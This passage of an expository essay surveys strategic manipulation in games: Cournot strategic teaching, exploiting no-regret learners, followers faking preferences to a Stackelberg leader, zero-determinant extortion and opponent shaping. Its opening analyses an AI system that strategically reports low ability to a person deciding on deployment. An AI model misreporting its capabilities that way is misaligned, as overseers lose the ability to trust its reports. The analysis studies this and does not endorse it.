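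Nash equilibria exist in finite II-MAIDs where players remember their past moves, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue they fit these games poorly. The person knows the game the system imagines isn't real, so in an equilibrium the person may act at random there. The system would have no reason to expect that, because it thinks the person believes the game is real and reasons well.

Their alternative cuts off the beliefs at a finite depth and solves the game from the bottom up. At the deepest layer, the system supposes that the person expects a truthful report. The person's best reply is then to deploy whenever the system reports low ability, and the system's best reply to that is always to report low ability. The real person anticipates this and deploys only if the report matches what they can see.

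As in level-k models, the answer depends on what the modeller assumes about the lowest level of reasoning. If the system instead supposed that the person expected every report to be "low", the imagined person would learn nothing about ability from a report. Deploying would then be worth 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 to that person on average, against 0 for refusing, so the system would expect deployment after a "low" report whatever the true ability was.

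## Steering an opponent who learns: Cournot firms, algorithms and faked preferences

The sender who posed as random had to work out what the receiver would believe after each offer. If an opponent only adjusts to past results, the manipulator just needs to know the opponent's rule and can then choose each action partly for its effect on the next reply.

The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described such a rule in 1838. Each firm looks at what its rival last produced and chooses the output that would be most profitable if the rival produced the same amount again. Game theorists call this best-reply dynamics.

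Suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces q earns x · (12 − q − x), which is highest when x = 6 − q/2. In equilibrium both firms produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Two firms that follow Cournot's rule approach this equilibrium because their errors halve each round. If one produces one unit too many, the other replies with half a unit too few.

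Now suppose that firm 1 abandons the rule and produces 6 in every round:

| Round | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 onwards | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

Firm 1 loses 4 in the first round and gains 2 in each later round, so it is ahead from the fourth round on. Firm 2's profit falls from 16 to 9. Customers benefit because the price drops from 4 to 3.

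A firm that could commit to an output before its rival moved would also choose 6 and earn 18, so firm 1 gets the leader's payoff without committing to anything. Once firm 2 produces 3, firm 1 could earn 20.25 for one round by cutting its output to 4.5. Firm 2 would then produce more, so firm 1 needs only enough patience to forgo that one-round gain.

From the second round on, firm 2 predicts firm 1's output correctly, but it wrongly treats that output as fixed. Firm 1 produces 6 only because firm 2 responds by producing less. If firm 2 kept producing 4, it would earn 8 a round instead of 9, but firm 1 would earn 12 instead of 18 and would have no reason to keep producing 6. Holding out is risky, because if both firms insist on producing 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

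### Beating the leader's payoff

Firm 1 can do even better by varying its output. Suppose it repeats the cycle 12, 8, 6, 4, while firm 2 keeps replying to the previous round and the price can't fall below zero:

| Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

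Firm 1 produces enough to drive firm 2 out of the market for a round, then profits while firm 2 gradually returns. Firm 1's profit averages 19, more than the leader's 18, and firm 2's averages 5.75.

Firm 2's forecast is now wrong in every round. If firm 2 always chose a best reply to firm 1's actual output, firm 1 could earn at most a leader's payoff. Firm 1 can earn more only because firm 2 is replying to its wrong forecast instead.

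### People against learning machines

Economists call this kind of behaviour strategic teaching. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2002) models a mixture of players who adapt to their own experience and sophisticated players who foresee that others will adapt. A far-sighted sophisticated player may accept lower payoffs now to change what the others learn. The model offers an explanation of how people build reputations, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that it predicted behaviour better than a standard model in which players are unsure of one another's type.

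To see whether people teach when they have the chance, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 681 people play a duopoly against computers for 40 rounds. Most of them played online for a place on a high-score list, and 50 played in a laboratory for money. The game was a scaled-up version of the one above. In equilibrium each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296, while a leader produces 54 and earns 1,458 and a follower produces 27 and earns 729. Participants knew that the computer used a fixed rule but not which one. The researchers programmed five rules, with some randomness to make them harder to guess. These are the average outputs in the main online version:

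| Computer's rule | How it works | Participants' output | Computer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Replies to the participant's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Replies to the participant's whole record | 46.1 | 31.9 |
| Trial and error | Keeps moving in one direction while profits rise | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement | Repeats outputs that have earned more | 47.5 | 35.7 |
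| Imitation | Copies whoever earned more last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

Against the best-reply computer, average outputs come close to those of a leader and a follower. Dürsch and colleagues counted participants as leaders if they produced at least 50 in 36 or more of the 40 rounds. Of those who faced this computer, 19% met this threshold the first time they played and 32% when they played again. One participant played the best-reply computer three times and left the comments "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". This person repeated the cycle 108, 70, 54, 42, which earns an expected 1,520 a round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible cycle.

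The experiment also helps separate the benefit of predicting an opponent from the benefit of influencing it. Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who knew exactly what the computer would do next, including the random part, and chose the best reply without considering later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this simulated player against the best-reply, reinforcement and trial-and-error computers. They couldn't have predicted better, so they must have gained by changing what the computer did later. Some of them may also have been unusually keen, since online participants chose whether to play again, and one played 31 times.

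First-time players did less well. They produced far more than the equilibrium output, but against the best-reply, fictitious-play and trial-and-error computers they earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit on average. A high individual profit doesn't always mean that the player taught the computer. The most successful participant averaged a profit of 2,117 because a reinforcement computer happened to get stuck at an output of about 10.

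Only the imitation computer resisted exploitation. Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. If a participant produces 54 to push the computer down to 27, the computer therefore copies the 54, and both earn nothing. The imitator earned more than its human opponents on average, but profits on both sides fell over time.

People may teach other people less than they teach computers. In a similar experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler with only human players, average output was about 9% below the equilibrium, whereas people playing against the computers produced 33% above it. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about fairness towards other people, fear retaliation, or think a person is harder to fool than a program. Incentives also mattered, as laboratory participants paid according to profit produced 42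 on average, while those who received a flat fee or nothing produced about 48. The online results therefore probably overstate how aggressively people would play with money at stake.

### Why learning rules invite teaching

The trouble extends beyond these few rules. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021) considers every learning rule that is "uncoupled", meaning it uses a player's own payoffs and everyone's past actions but not the other players' payoffs. Any uncoupled rule that reliably leads to equilibrium has a weakness.

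Schipper demonstrates this with a small game based on a Cournot duopoly. Rowena picks a row, Colin picks a column, and Rowena's payoff comes first:

| | Column a | Column b |
|---|---|---|
| Row b | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Row c | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Row b is always better for Rowena, so Colin should choose column b, and both get 13. In an imaginary second game, Row c gives Rowena 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, and nothing else changes. Row c is then always better for her, and Colin should choose column a. Colin's learning rule can't use Rowena's payoffs, so he can distinguish the two games only by what she does. If she plays the real game exactly as she would play the imaginary one, Colin learns to choose column a. Rowena then gets 15 and Colin gets 7, instead of 13 each.

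So if such a rule leads to equilibrium in all finite games, an opponent has a reason to stop using it and start teaching. On average across all two-player games with a pure-strategy equilibrium, the teacher can secure at least the leader's payoff. Schipper finds exceptions only in "strategically trivial" games, where players can find an equilibrium action from their own payoffs alone, such as a game in which one outcome is best for everyone.

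Rowena needs to know Colin's payoffs to choose the right pretence. Schipper shows that if she doesn't know them, she can first learn them from his behaviour, as long as his rule uses a limited number of past rounds and she can remember more rounds than that. Colin could protect himself by calculating an equilibrium from both players' payoffs and ignoring what Rowena does. But he would need to know her payoffs, which she has a reason to misrepresent.

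### Learning without regret

Computer scientists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which compares what it earned with what the best single action would have earned. Write u(i, a) for what action a would have paid in round i, and a(i) for the action the algorithm chose. After n rounds, the average regret is

(1/n) · [maxₐ Σᵢ u(i, a) − Σᵢ u(i, a(i))]

An algorithm is a no-regret learner if its expected average regret falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever its opponents do. Clempner's "no-regret" strategies don't meet this definition. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this a minimum standard of rationality, since a player who always chose the best reply would also meet it. In the four-round cycle above, firm 2 earned 5.75 a round but would have earned 6.75 by always producing 3. Its average regret stays at 1 however long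 the cycle continues, so best-reply dynamics is not a no-regret learner.

An algorithm must randomise to pass. If an opponent can predict each choice for certain, it can set the payoff to 0 for the chosen action and 1 for all the others. The algorithm then always gets 0, while at least one fixed action would have got 1 at least half the time.

One common solution is to give each action a weight that grows with the payoffs it would have earned, and to choose each action with probability proportional to its weight. In a simple version, the weight doubles with each point. If action A would have earned 7 points so far and action B 4, their weights are 128 and 16, and the algorithm chooses A 89% of the time. With a slower growth rate suited to the length of the game, the expected regret per round after n rounds is at most 2h · √(ln k / n), where k is the number of actions and payoffs range from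 0 to h. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, this is less than 0.017.

### What a manipulator can secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a manipulator can get as close as it likes to the leader's payoff against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated action. An action is weakly dominated if some other action or mixture of actions would match or beat it whatever the manipulator did.

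The manipulator plays the leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. In the two-by-two game of the first section, where the leader's payoff was 3.5, the manipulator can play Up with probability 0.49. The learner would build up regret if it kept choosing Left, so it must choose Right in nearly all rounds, and the manipulator averages close to 3.49.

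This removes one condition on the leader's advantage described in the first section, that the follower must observe the leader's odds and believe them. A no-regret learner needs no announcement, because its own results push it towards the reply the manipulator wants. The manipulator must still know the leader's strategy and have enough rounds for the learner to settle.

Deng and colleagues also found three situations in which the manipulator can't do noticeably better than the leader's payoff. In the first, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In the second, the learner has only two actions, which is why nobody can average more than 3.5 against a no-regret learner in the two-by-two game. In the third, the learner protects itself by meeting a stricter standard of regret.

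### How to exploit a learner that has no regrets

With three actions, a no-regret learner can lose much more. Deng and colleagues show this for "mean-based" algorithms, which almost always choose an action whose record so far is the best or close to it. Many popular algorithms are mean-based, including common versions of multiplicative weights. In the game below, the manipulator picks the row and its payoff comes first. In place of 0.1, the original game has a number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

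| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a leader can't achieve this reliably. If the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the leader gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. The leader's payoff is therefore 0.

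Over 1,000 rounds, however, the manipulator can play Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. Suppose, for simplicity, that the learner always picks the action with the best record:

| Rounds | Manipulator | Learner | Manipulator's gain | Learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

By round 500, Left would have earned the learner 50 points, Right 0 and Middle −500. When the manipulator switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply in every round, but its total takes the whole second half to recover from −500, so in the meantime the learner chooses Right. The manipulator averages 0.9 a round instead of 0.

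The learner ends with a total of 0. Always playing Right or always playing Middle would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450, so by the usual measure it has no regret. It also does as well as the follower of a committed leader, who would have got 0 by playing Right. But it would have earned 450 more points by choosing Middle in the last 450 rounds. Whether the manipulator harmed the learner therefore depends again on the baseline.

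To maximize its payoff, a manipulator has to plan how to change the learner's running totals over time, because those totals determine the learner's next action. Deng and colleagues reduced this planning task to a control problem but left open how to solve it.

### Learners that resist

The learner in the example could have noticed that Middle would have been better whenever it chose Right. Swap regret measures such mistakes by how much the learner would have gained if, every time it played a given action, it had played the best substitute for that action instead. Replacing Right with Middle would have gained 450 points over 1,000 rounds, so the learner's swap regret averaged 0.45 a round. A no-swap-regret learner reduces this average to zero over time.

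This protects the learner because it limits what the manipulator can earn against each of the learner's actions. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the manipulator played each row some fraction of the time. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must be a best reply, or very nearly one, to that mixture of rows. The manipulator therefore earned no more in those rounds, apart from a small error, than a leader could earn by committing to the same mixture. The same is true of the rounds where the learner played Left or Middle, so the manipulator can't noticeably beat the leader's payoff overall.

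The argument also explains why two-action learners are safe. Such a learner can replace Left with Right, replace Right with Left, or exchange the two. The regret for the exchange is the sum of the regrets for the two single replacements, and an ordinary no-regret learner already eliminates both.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse. If an algorithm doesn't keep its swap regret low, a manipulator playing against it can earn substantially more than the leader's payoff in at least one game. Low swap regret isn't hard to achieve, because Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

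No-swap-regret learning has a drawback, though, when the manipulator doesn't know the learner's payoffs and has to discover the leader's strategy by trial and error. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which this takes a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but a number that grows exponentially with the number of actions against mean-based learners. An algorithm that caps what a well-informed manipulator can gain may therefore help an uninformed one reach the leader's payoff, so which algorithm is safer depends on how much the manipulator already knows.

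The manipulator's guarantee is also weaker when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the manipulator gets less than a leader would if the followers replied with a Nash equilibrium between themselves. The learners' actions can become correlated over time, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow. The manipulator can secure only what a leader would get from followers whose actions are correlated in this way.

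Hartline connects these results to algorithmic collusion, in which pricing algorithms keep prices high, and cites work from 2024 and 2025 on regulating it using regret guarantees and the resistance of no-swap-regret algorithms to manipulation. Under a standard based on regret, a regulator would compare a program's earnings with what other prices would have earned. The advantage is that the regulator wouldn't need to decide what the program intended, though it would need to know the firm's costs.

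### The follower who fakes its preferences

So far the manipulator has acted as the leader and the learner as the follower. But a leader needs to know the follower's payoffs to choose the best commitment, and may have to learn them from the follower's replies. The follower can then manipulate the leader by replying as though its payoffs were different.

The two-by-two game shows how. As before, the leader picks the row and its payoff comes first:

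| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Against an honest follower, the leader commits to equal odds, which gives it 3.5 and the follower 0.5. If the follower instead chooses Left whatever the leader does, the leader concludes that the follower always prefers Left, commits to Up and gets 2. The follower gets 1, its highest possible payoff. This is the same outcome as when both choose at once, so the pretence removes everything the leader gained by committing.

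Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, showed that a follower can bring about an outcome in this way exactly when it gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. This is the highest average payoff the leader can guarantee itself however the follower replies. In this game it is 2, which the leader gets by playing Up.

The follower could therefore also steer the leader to Down and Right, where the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 1. To do so, it acts as though it preferred Left against Up but were indifferent between the columns against Down. The leader then expects the follower to choose Left if it plays Up with any positive probability, which would give the leader at most 2. It commits to Down instead, and the follower breaks the tie by choosing Right. The follower does just as well as with the other pretence, and the leader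 gets 3 instead of 2.

Threats explain the general result. When the leader plays the strategy the follower wants, the follower gives the reply it wants to be known for, and otherwise it gives the reply that is worst for the leader. A suspicious leader might notice that no real preferences would produce this pattern. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that for any outcome the follower could reach by threats, it can efficiently compute an ordinary payoff table that leads the leader to the same outcome. A leader therefore can't rule out deception just by checking whether the follower's replies are consistent with real preferences.

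The gains can be large, as in one example by Birmpas and colleagues that resembles haggling. The leader can offer the follower all of a prize worth 1 or none of it, and the follower can accept or take an alternative. If the alternative is worth 0.1, the leader keeps the prize with probability 0.9, which leaves the follower just willing to accept. If the follower acts as though the alternative were worth 0.9, the leader keeps the prize with probability 0.1. The follower's average payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

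These calculations leave out what the follower loses by pretending while the leader is still learning. In the two-by-two game, the follower must answer Left even when the leader tries Down, which gives it a payoff of 0 instead of 1. The haggler must walk away from offers that are better than its real alternative. The follower also has to know the leader's payoffs to choose the best pretence. Pretending may not be worth the effort in a one-off encounter, but a follower who expects to deal with the same leader for years has a strong incentive to do it.

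Chen, Deng and Li (2025), in *Optimal private payoff manipulation against commitment in extensive-form games*, extended the analysis to games in which players take turns over several moves. They found efficient ways to compute the follower's best false payoffs in all four versions of the problem they considered. The versions differ partly in how the follower treats ties. An optimistic follower counts on reaching the best outcome consistent with its pretence, while a pessimistic one uses only false payoffs that lead to a single outcome. They also found that the follower can achieve at least as much when the leader can randomise as when it can't, so randomising, which gave the leader an extra half point against an honest follower, gives it no such advantage against one who lies well.

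### Leaders who expect to be deceived

A leader can do something about this if it knows what kinds of follower it might face. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, describe a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who chooses one to raid. Black-market prices vary, so the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each cell lists the payoffs of the ranger, a type-A poacher and a type-B poacher:

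| | Raid area 1 | Raid area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Patrol area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from either area. If it breaks the tie in the ranger's favour, it raids area 1 and the ranger gets 0.5. Against type B, the ranger divides its time equally between the areas and gets 0. But if a type-A poacher behaves like type B, it faces the equal patrols and raids area 1, averaging 1 instead of 0, while the ranger gets 0 instead of 0.5.

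The ranger can solve this by making the impersonation unprofitable. The ranger keeps the same plan for type A, but patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time against type B. A genuine type-B poacher now prefers area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only about 0.005. A type-A poacher who wants to pass for type B must raid area 2 too, where it would lose a third of a point on average, so it behaves honestly. The ranger averages almost 0.25 over the two types instead of 0. The earnings check against senders who pose as random penalized impersonation in the same way.

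Finding the best plan is much harder in larger games. Without deception, the leader could quickly work out its best strategy against each type separately. Gan and colleagues proved that once followers may lie, no efficient method can come close to the best plan in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The leader can still find the best plan efficiently if it may choose its strategy for each type by lottery and considers only plans under which no follower gains by lying.

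The method also requires the leader to have a complete list of possible types and know how likely each one is. The ranger might estimate these from past prices. A leader without such a list faces the follower that Birmpas and colleagues describe, which can imitate any preferences it likes.

A follower's deception can even benefit the leader. Gan and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player commits first. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A leader who knows these payoffs expects the follower to defect and so defects too. If the follower behaves as though it preferred to answer cooperation with cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, and both get −1 instead of −2. By Sobel's definitions, extended from messages to behaviour, the follower deceives the leader without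 damaging it. The follower must then keep cooperating, even though it could get 0 by defecting, because defecting even once would reveal its real preferences.

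## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The manipulators in the previous section had to plan around the way their targets learned. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a manipulator can instead fix how the two players' payoffs will relate, whatever the target does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this and called the greedy version extortion. They used the standard payoffs below, with the extorter picking the row and its payoff listed first:

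| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Repetition makes cooperation possible because players can reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It did very well in Robert Axelrod's 1980s tournaments between computer programs.

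### Linking the two scores

Suppose the extorter wants its gain over mutual defection to be three times the target's. The extorter looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the second column. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the extorter's move is listed first.

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates | Change from its last move | (Extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 · (target's payoff − 1) |
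|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the chance of cooperating with what the extorter just did. After CC, for example, it has just cooperated and will do so again with probability 11/13, a change of −2/13. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling for ever. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column must average zero too. If s(X) is the extorter's average payoff and s(Y) is the target's, then

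s(X) − 1 = 3 · (s(Y) − 1)

The target's behaviour determines how often each outcome occurs, but this equation holds however the target plays. After n rounds, the expected values of the two sides differ by at most 26/n, which is 0.026 after 1,000 rounds.

To enforce a different factor χ, the extorter sets the change after each outcome to φ · [(its payoff − 1) − χ · (target's payoff − 1)]. The number φ must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1, and here it is 1/26. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives tit-for-tat, which makes the two players' scores equal.

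Press and Dyson derived the result by a longer route. They wrote the players' average payoffs in terms of a determinant, a number computed from a square table. One column of the table depends only on the extorter's strategy, and the extorter can choose it to make the determinant zero. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies. Press and Dyson assumed that both players remember only the last round, but they proved that a longer memory wouldn't help the target. Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, points out that earlier studies assumed that the players' long-run averages converge. The bound of 26/n doesn't need that assumption.

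### The target's best reply

If the target always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. Let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after cooperating and 7/26 after defecting, so

x = (11/13) · x + (7/26) · (1 − x)

which gives x = 7/11. The extorter gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The target gets 3 or 0, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91.

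No other reply gives the target more. In each of the game's four outcomes, three times the extorter's payoff plus twice the target's is at most 15, so the same is true of their averages. Since the extorter's average must equal 3 · s(Y) − 2, this means that 11 · s(Y) − 6 is at most 15, and s(Y) is at most 21/11. Partial cooperation earns both players less:

| Target's reply | Extorter's average | Target's average |
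|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The target can end up cooperating fully without working out that this is its best reply. Press and Dyson simulated a target that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own score, against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run the target ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 while the extorter scored 3.94. They didn't prove that this always happens.

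The extorter can demand only so much, because it must leave the target some reason to cooperate. If the target always cooperates, an extorter with factor χ gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and the target gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). As χ grows, the extorter's payoff approaches 13/3, but the target's falls towards 1, which the target could get by defecting.

A player can also fix the other's score at any value from 1 to 3. If it cooperates with probability 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after CC, CD, DC and DD, the other player averages 2 whatever it does. No player can fix its own score this way.

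### An ultimatum that needs no lie

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes these strategies as allowing the "manipulation and extortion of opponents", though the target needn't believe anything false. The extorter could publish its four probabilities, and full cooperation would still be the target's best reply. Extortion therefore passes the full-disclosure test, as the leader's commitment did in the first section.

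The extorter's advantage again comes from committing to a strategy that it has a reason to abandon, since it could earn 5 a round by always defecting against a target that always cooperates. The target gets 0.91 more a round than from mutual defection but 1.09 less than from mutual cooperation, so whether extortion harms the target depends on which of these is the baseline.

A target that understands this can refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare its position to that of the receiver in an ultimatum game, who can accept an unfair split or leave both players with nothing. In each round of mutual defection, the target earns 10/11 less than if it had submitted, and the extorter earns 30/11 less. If the extorter gives in and both players then cooperate, the target earns 12/11 more per round than it would by submitting. Fifty rounds of mutual cooperation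 would therefore make up for 60 rounds of refusal.

The greedier the demand, the less the target loses by refusing it. With an extortion factor of 30, refusing loses the target only 0.11 a round, while the extorter loses 3.26. But refusal works only if the extorter is watching and can change its strategy. Press and Dyson imagine an extorter that sets its strategy and then leaves, so the target gains nothing by resisting.

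Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about these strategies could agree to fix each other's score at 3. Neither could then gain by cheating, and each could punish the other. But the agreement would be fragile, because a player whose score is fixed also loses nothing by cheating.

### How people respond to extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports a test of extortion on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

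Some students faced an extorter. Others faced a generous strategy, which also ties the two scores together but makes the program bear more of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Both kinds reward a student for cooperating. This table gives the program's average payoff per round, in euros:

| Program's strategy | Students | If the student always cooperated | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
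| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 16 | 0.37 | 0.192 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 14 | 0.33 | 0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 0.30 | 0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 0.30 | 0.237 |

The extorters earned more than the students they played, as their strategies guarantee, but less than the generous programs earned. Students earned about €0.13 a round against the strong extorter and €0.28 against the most generous program. They cooperated in 34% of rounds against extorters and 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

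The students punished the extorter at their own expense by withholding cooperation. A student who cooperated 10% less against the strong extorter lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029, 2.6 times as much. This is close to the factor of 3 that the program enforced.

It's less certain that the students meant to punish anyone. Slow learning alone can't explain the difference, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had influenced them. But they also tended to copy their opponent, cooperating 81% of the time after it cooperated and 22% of the time after it defected. The extorters opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, while the generous programs opened with cooperation. A student who played tit-for-tat out of habit would therefore have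 got stuck at mutual defection with an extorter without noticing any unfairness. And since the students didn't know that their opponent's strategy was fixed, some may have kept defecting in the hope of better terms.

Later experiments suggest that extortion pays in some settings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported the opposite ranking in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants had more power than others, and in one version of the game the more powerful players could replace a partner. In that version, 13 of the 29 powerful players behaved like extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other powerful players, and their partners averaged 16.1. The players chose for themselves whether to extort, so some of the difference may be due to the partners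 they happened to have.

Participants in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* played 49 rounds against each other, and in some groups a €10 bonus rewarded competitive success. Those who acted like extorters outdid their partners but earned less from the game itself than generous players in groups without a bonus, so only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. Extorters didn't become more cooperative when their partners punished them by defecting. The bonus gave them a reason to ignore the punishment, which made their refusal to back down more credible.

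People may also prefer stubborn representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which subgroups elected representatives to play a game where the players together had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Voters favoured representatives who contributed little and got the other subgroups to make up the difference.

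D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. This fits the theory well, because people usually cannot commit to a strategy they would rather abandon.

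### Why extorters do badly in a crowd

Press and Dyson called a target that changes its strategy to raise its score an "evolutionary" player. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the term in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), an online discussion of the result. They argued that such a player adapts rather than evolves, because only populations evolve. In a population, a successful strategy spreads until the players using it mostly play each other.

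When two extorters each enforce a factor of 3, each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players average 1. An unconditional cooperator who joins a population of extorters averages 1.91, so cooperators spread. With only these two strategies, the population settles when five ninths of it are cooperators and everyone averages about 2.5. But a player who always defects would then average 3.2, so defectors could invade this mixture.

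Adami and Hintze argued in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) that a strategy can outscore its opponents and still be evolutionarily unstable. In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), the mathematician Mike Shulman describes a tournament of about 20 programs in which Stewart and Plotkin tested these strategies. An extorter with a factor of 2 came second in the number of opponents it outscored but second to last in total points. The program that always defected outscored the most opponents and had the lowest total. Tit-for-tat never outscores an opponent, but it does well in total points because it cooperates with every program that is willing to cooperate.

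Stewart and Plotkin also entered a generous strategy whose payoff falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent's. Shulman gives one version, which always cooperates after CC and DC, and cooperates with probability 1/8 after CD and 1/4 after DD. It scored about one percentage point more than an established forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which scored about five points more than plain tit-for-tat. Hilbe and colleagues report that generous strategies also evolve under a wide range of conditions.

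Extortion can survive under narrower conditions. According to Hilbe and colleagues, extorters must either stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than the others change theirs. Changing slowly acts as a commitment, because the faster player ends up adapting to the slower one. *The Art of War* reports another condition from Adami and Hintze's work, that extorters can recognise their opponents. They could then cooperate with one another and extort everyone else. Extortion is therefore more plausible between a few players of unequal power than in a large population of equals.

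### Agents that shape how others learn

Press and Dyson designed their extorter by hand. Machine-learning researchers in a field called opponent shaping have since trained agents to find such strategies themselves. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning, and therefore its later behaviour.

The first such method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Suppose each player has one adjustable number, θ₁ or θ₂, and receives a payoff V₁ or V₂ that depends on both. An ordinary learner treats the other player as fixed and moves its own number in the direction that raises its payoff. LOLA assumes that its opponent is about to take such a step, of size η, and considers how its own choice will change that step. It therefore adds a second term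 to the usual update:

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δ · η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here δ is LOLA's own step size. In the second term, the first derivative measures how much the opponent's number affects LOLA's payoff, and the second measures how much LOLA can change the direction in which the opponent learns.

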